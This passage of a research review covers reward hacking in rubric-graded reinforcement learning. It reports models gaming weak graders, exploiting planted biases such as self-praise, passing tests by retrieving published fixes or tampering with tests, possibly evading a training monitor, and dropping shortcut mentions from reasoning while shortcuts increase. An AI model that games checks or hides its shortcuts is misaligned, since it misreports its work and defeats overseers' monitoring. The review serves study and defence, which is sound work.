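1. A model reads the task, the rubric and information about the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
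2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A second model scores frames from the recording against the rubric.

Writing the whole list in advance takes less compute than letting an agent explore, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the grader can't react if the page behaves unexpectedly.

With this grader as the reward, the models scored higher on test tasks and the length of their code stayed stable. The Qwen team explains that the reward now comes from the page's behaviour rather than its source code. That is only partly true, because the second model still receives the source code along with the frames. Using the page removes one important reason for the grader to guess, but a model could still learn to write code that the grader overrates.

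In a separate experiment, the team had the interactive grader choose the best of four attempts at each task and fine-tuned a model on the chosen attempts. The model's score rose from 78 to 84, as judged by people rather than by the grader. But the team compared the model only with its version before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the extra training examples rather than the grader's choices.

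### Fooling the grader and exploiting the rubric

A model can raise its score without improving, either by persuading the grader that it met a criterion when it didn't, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse at things the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three more capable models from different companies checked the results but had no influence on training.

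The table shows the weighted share of criteria that the model had newly "learned" to meet but that, according to the whole panel, were not met at all.

| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| False new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no clear rise |
| False new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no clear rise |

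By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the apparent progress was false. On HealthBench, the separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline did not show in the weak grader's own scores, which were still at or near their highest when training ended.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted work that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong grader made only about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Code rubrics can easily cause the first kind of mistake. For example, "Fixes the bug and updates every caller" should be two criteria, because a grader may give full marks for the fix alone.

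A better grader did not solve the second problem. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong grader, three judge models using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same three judge models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

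Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The trained model met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model with different weights. The judges that graded without a rubric were also models, so people might have disagreed with them.

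In a code rubric, the same imbalance would reward extra tests, input checks and documentation, which agents already add in large quantities. But shifting the weight to prohibitions would reward empty patches, unless the rubric makes fixing the bug a blocker.

### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore built a grader with a known bias. One model scored each answer normally, and another added 0.5 to the score whenever the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a specific format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against each version of the grader on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical questions.

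The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training, because training then reinforced the feature along with the good work. This is a reason to worry about features that usually accompany good code, such as explanatory comments or statements that the tests pass.

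| | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bias for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bias for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bias toward self-praise did the most damage on both benchmarks and left the model worse than before training. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so the experiment shows more about how hacking develops than about how much harm an ordinary grader's biases would do.

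### Monitoring how an agent passed the tests

Training on tests has a similar problem, because an agent can pass by, for example, looking up the published fix or interfering with the tests. The Qwen team had already removed several such shortcuts from its training tasks. In a review of one model's runs, most of the remaining shortcuts were associated with lower success rates. But the 4.3% of runs that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, and reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that passes the tests.

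The team's response was to monitor the trajectory. The monitor searches the record of commands, network access and edits for known kinds of shortcut, and the training program penalises the runs it flags. At intervals, an agent reads recent runs to look for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. (GAGAR similarly gives zero reward to attempts that relied on a leaked answer.)

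The table gives the average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model scores almost 8 points lower than the first model on the tests alone, but its legitimate passes are 20 points higher. That gain is partly due to how the team counted, because the first model might have solved some tasks legitimately if it hadn't taken a shortcut.

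The fall to 0.56% is also less certain than it looks, because the monitor that counted the shortcuts was also used in training. A model that had learned to avoid detection by that monitor would produce the same figure. Updating the list makes this less likely, but a monitor that wasn't used in training would be a better check.

### Penalising what the model writes

A monitor or rubric applied to the whole trajectory may also cover the model's written reasoning. Suppose an agent writes "I'll skip the slow tests and say they passed", and the grader takes off points. The agent can avoid the penalty next time by running the tests or, more easily, by skipping them again without writing the sentence.

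Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

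If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who watched only the language would have thought the model was improving.

This was one small run, separate from any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That supports the explanation that the model stopped mentioning them because its reasoning was being graded. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward could make agents more capable and better behaved when optimisation was light. Google's result shows why that benefit may not last.

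Rubrics for whole runs are exposed to this risk because a trajectory normally includes the agent's messages. For training, it is safest to remove the reasoning before grading and grade only commands, edits and results. Researchers can still read the reasoning to look for problems, as long as what they find there doesn't lower the reward. Without the reasoning, a grader may not be able to tell a careless omission from a deliberate one. Rewarding good reasoning has a related flaw, because a model can learn to write that it has confirmed a fix without checking it.

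### Defences against gaming

Some defences begin before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial methods to find and repair faults in a rubric, and FrontierCode similarly tests its own rubrics by trying to cheat them. This can remove the loopholes these attacks find, but a model in training may find others.

Keeping the rubric secret offers little protection. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw the criteria but still learned from the rewards how to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time. But if the criteria have equal weights and the same number remain each time, the average reward equals the score on the full rubric, so the method can't supply a missing criterion or correct a bias that affects the grader's marks on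 every criterion.

Other researchers write new criteria during training, for example by comparing pairs of the model's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work because a fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. They list updating the rubric as a next step but did not test it.

A held-out grader can reveal gaming, though it doesn't prevent it. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the model's answers to tasks unlike those in training, using both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. If the training grader's scores keep rising and the stronger grader's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training grader. The paper also tracks the reward on the training tasks, because a defence might reduce hacking only by slowing down all learning. The stronger grader's scores must not count toward the reward, or the model will start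 to exploit that grader as well.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so it could help researchers decide when to stop training. But it can't detect a bad rubric, because a model can learn bad criteria just as well as good ones.

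### Do graders have to be rebuilt as models improve?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the policy is the model in training. Graders would therefore need to be rebuilt repeatedly. This is plausible, but the main experiments don't test it directly. The monitoring experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, and the web experiment compares different grader designs. Both show that a better grader helps, but neither compares a fixed grader with an updated version of the same grader over the same training run.

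Evidence also suggests that a fixed rubric can help. Without a planted bias, the model that Wang and colleagues trained improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. But HealthBench is itself a rubric that mostly rewards including things, and the same training lowered the model's score on a general writing benchmark from 4.5 to 4.1. The Qwen team's improvement from 78 to 84 in human evaluation is more convincing, and the grader stayed the same throughout.

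In another experiment, the team used a fixed grader to select training examples of whole programs that a model had written from specifications. A smaller model scored 23.5 when trained on the selected examples and 21.6 when trained on the same number of random ones. It scored 24.8 when trained on all the examples, about twice as many, so the grader mostly saved training time.

These results probably differ from the failures largely because of how long a model trains against one grader. Choosing the best of four attempts once gives a model few chances to find the grader's flaws, whereas hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning give it many. A fixed rubric is therefore reasonable for selecting examples, or for a short training run that stops when a held-out grader's score levels off. The case for updating the rubric is much better with longer runs and stronger models.

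Revising a grader's instructions doesn't always improve its accuracy. For the whole-program tasks, the Qwen team revised the instructions after finding that the grader often judged code without running it and sometimes repaired the code before grading it. The fourth version picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% with the first. The fifth version added longer lists of prohibitions, and the figure fell to 59.6%.
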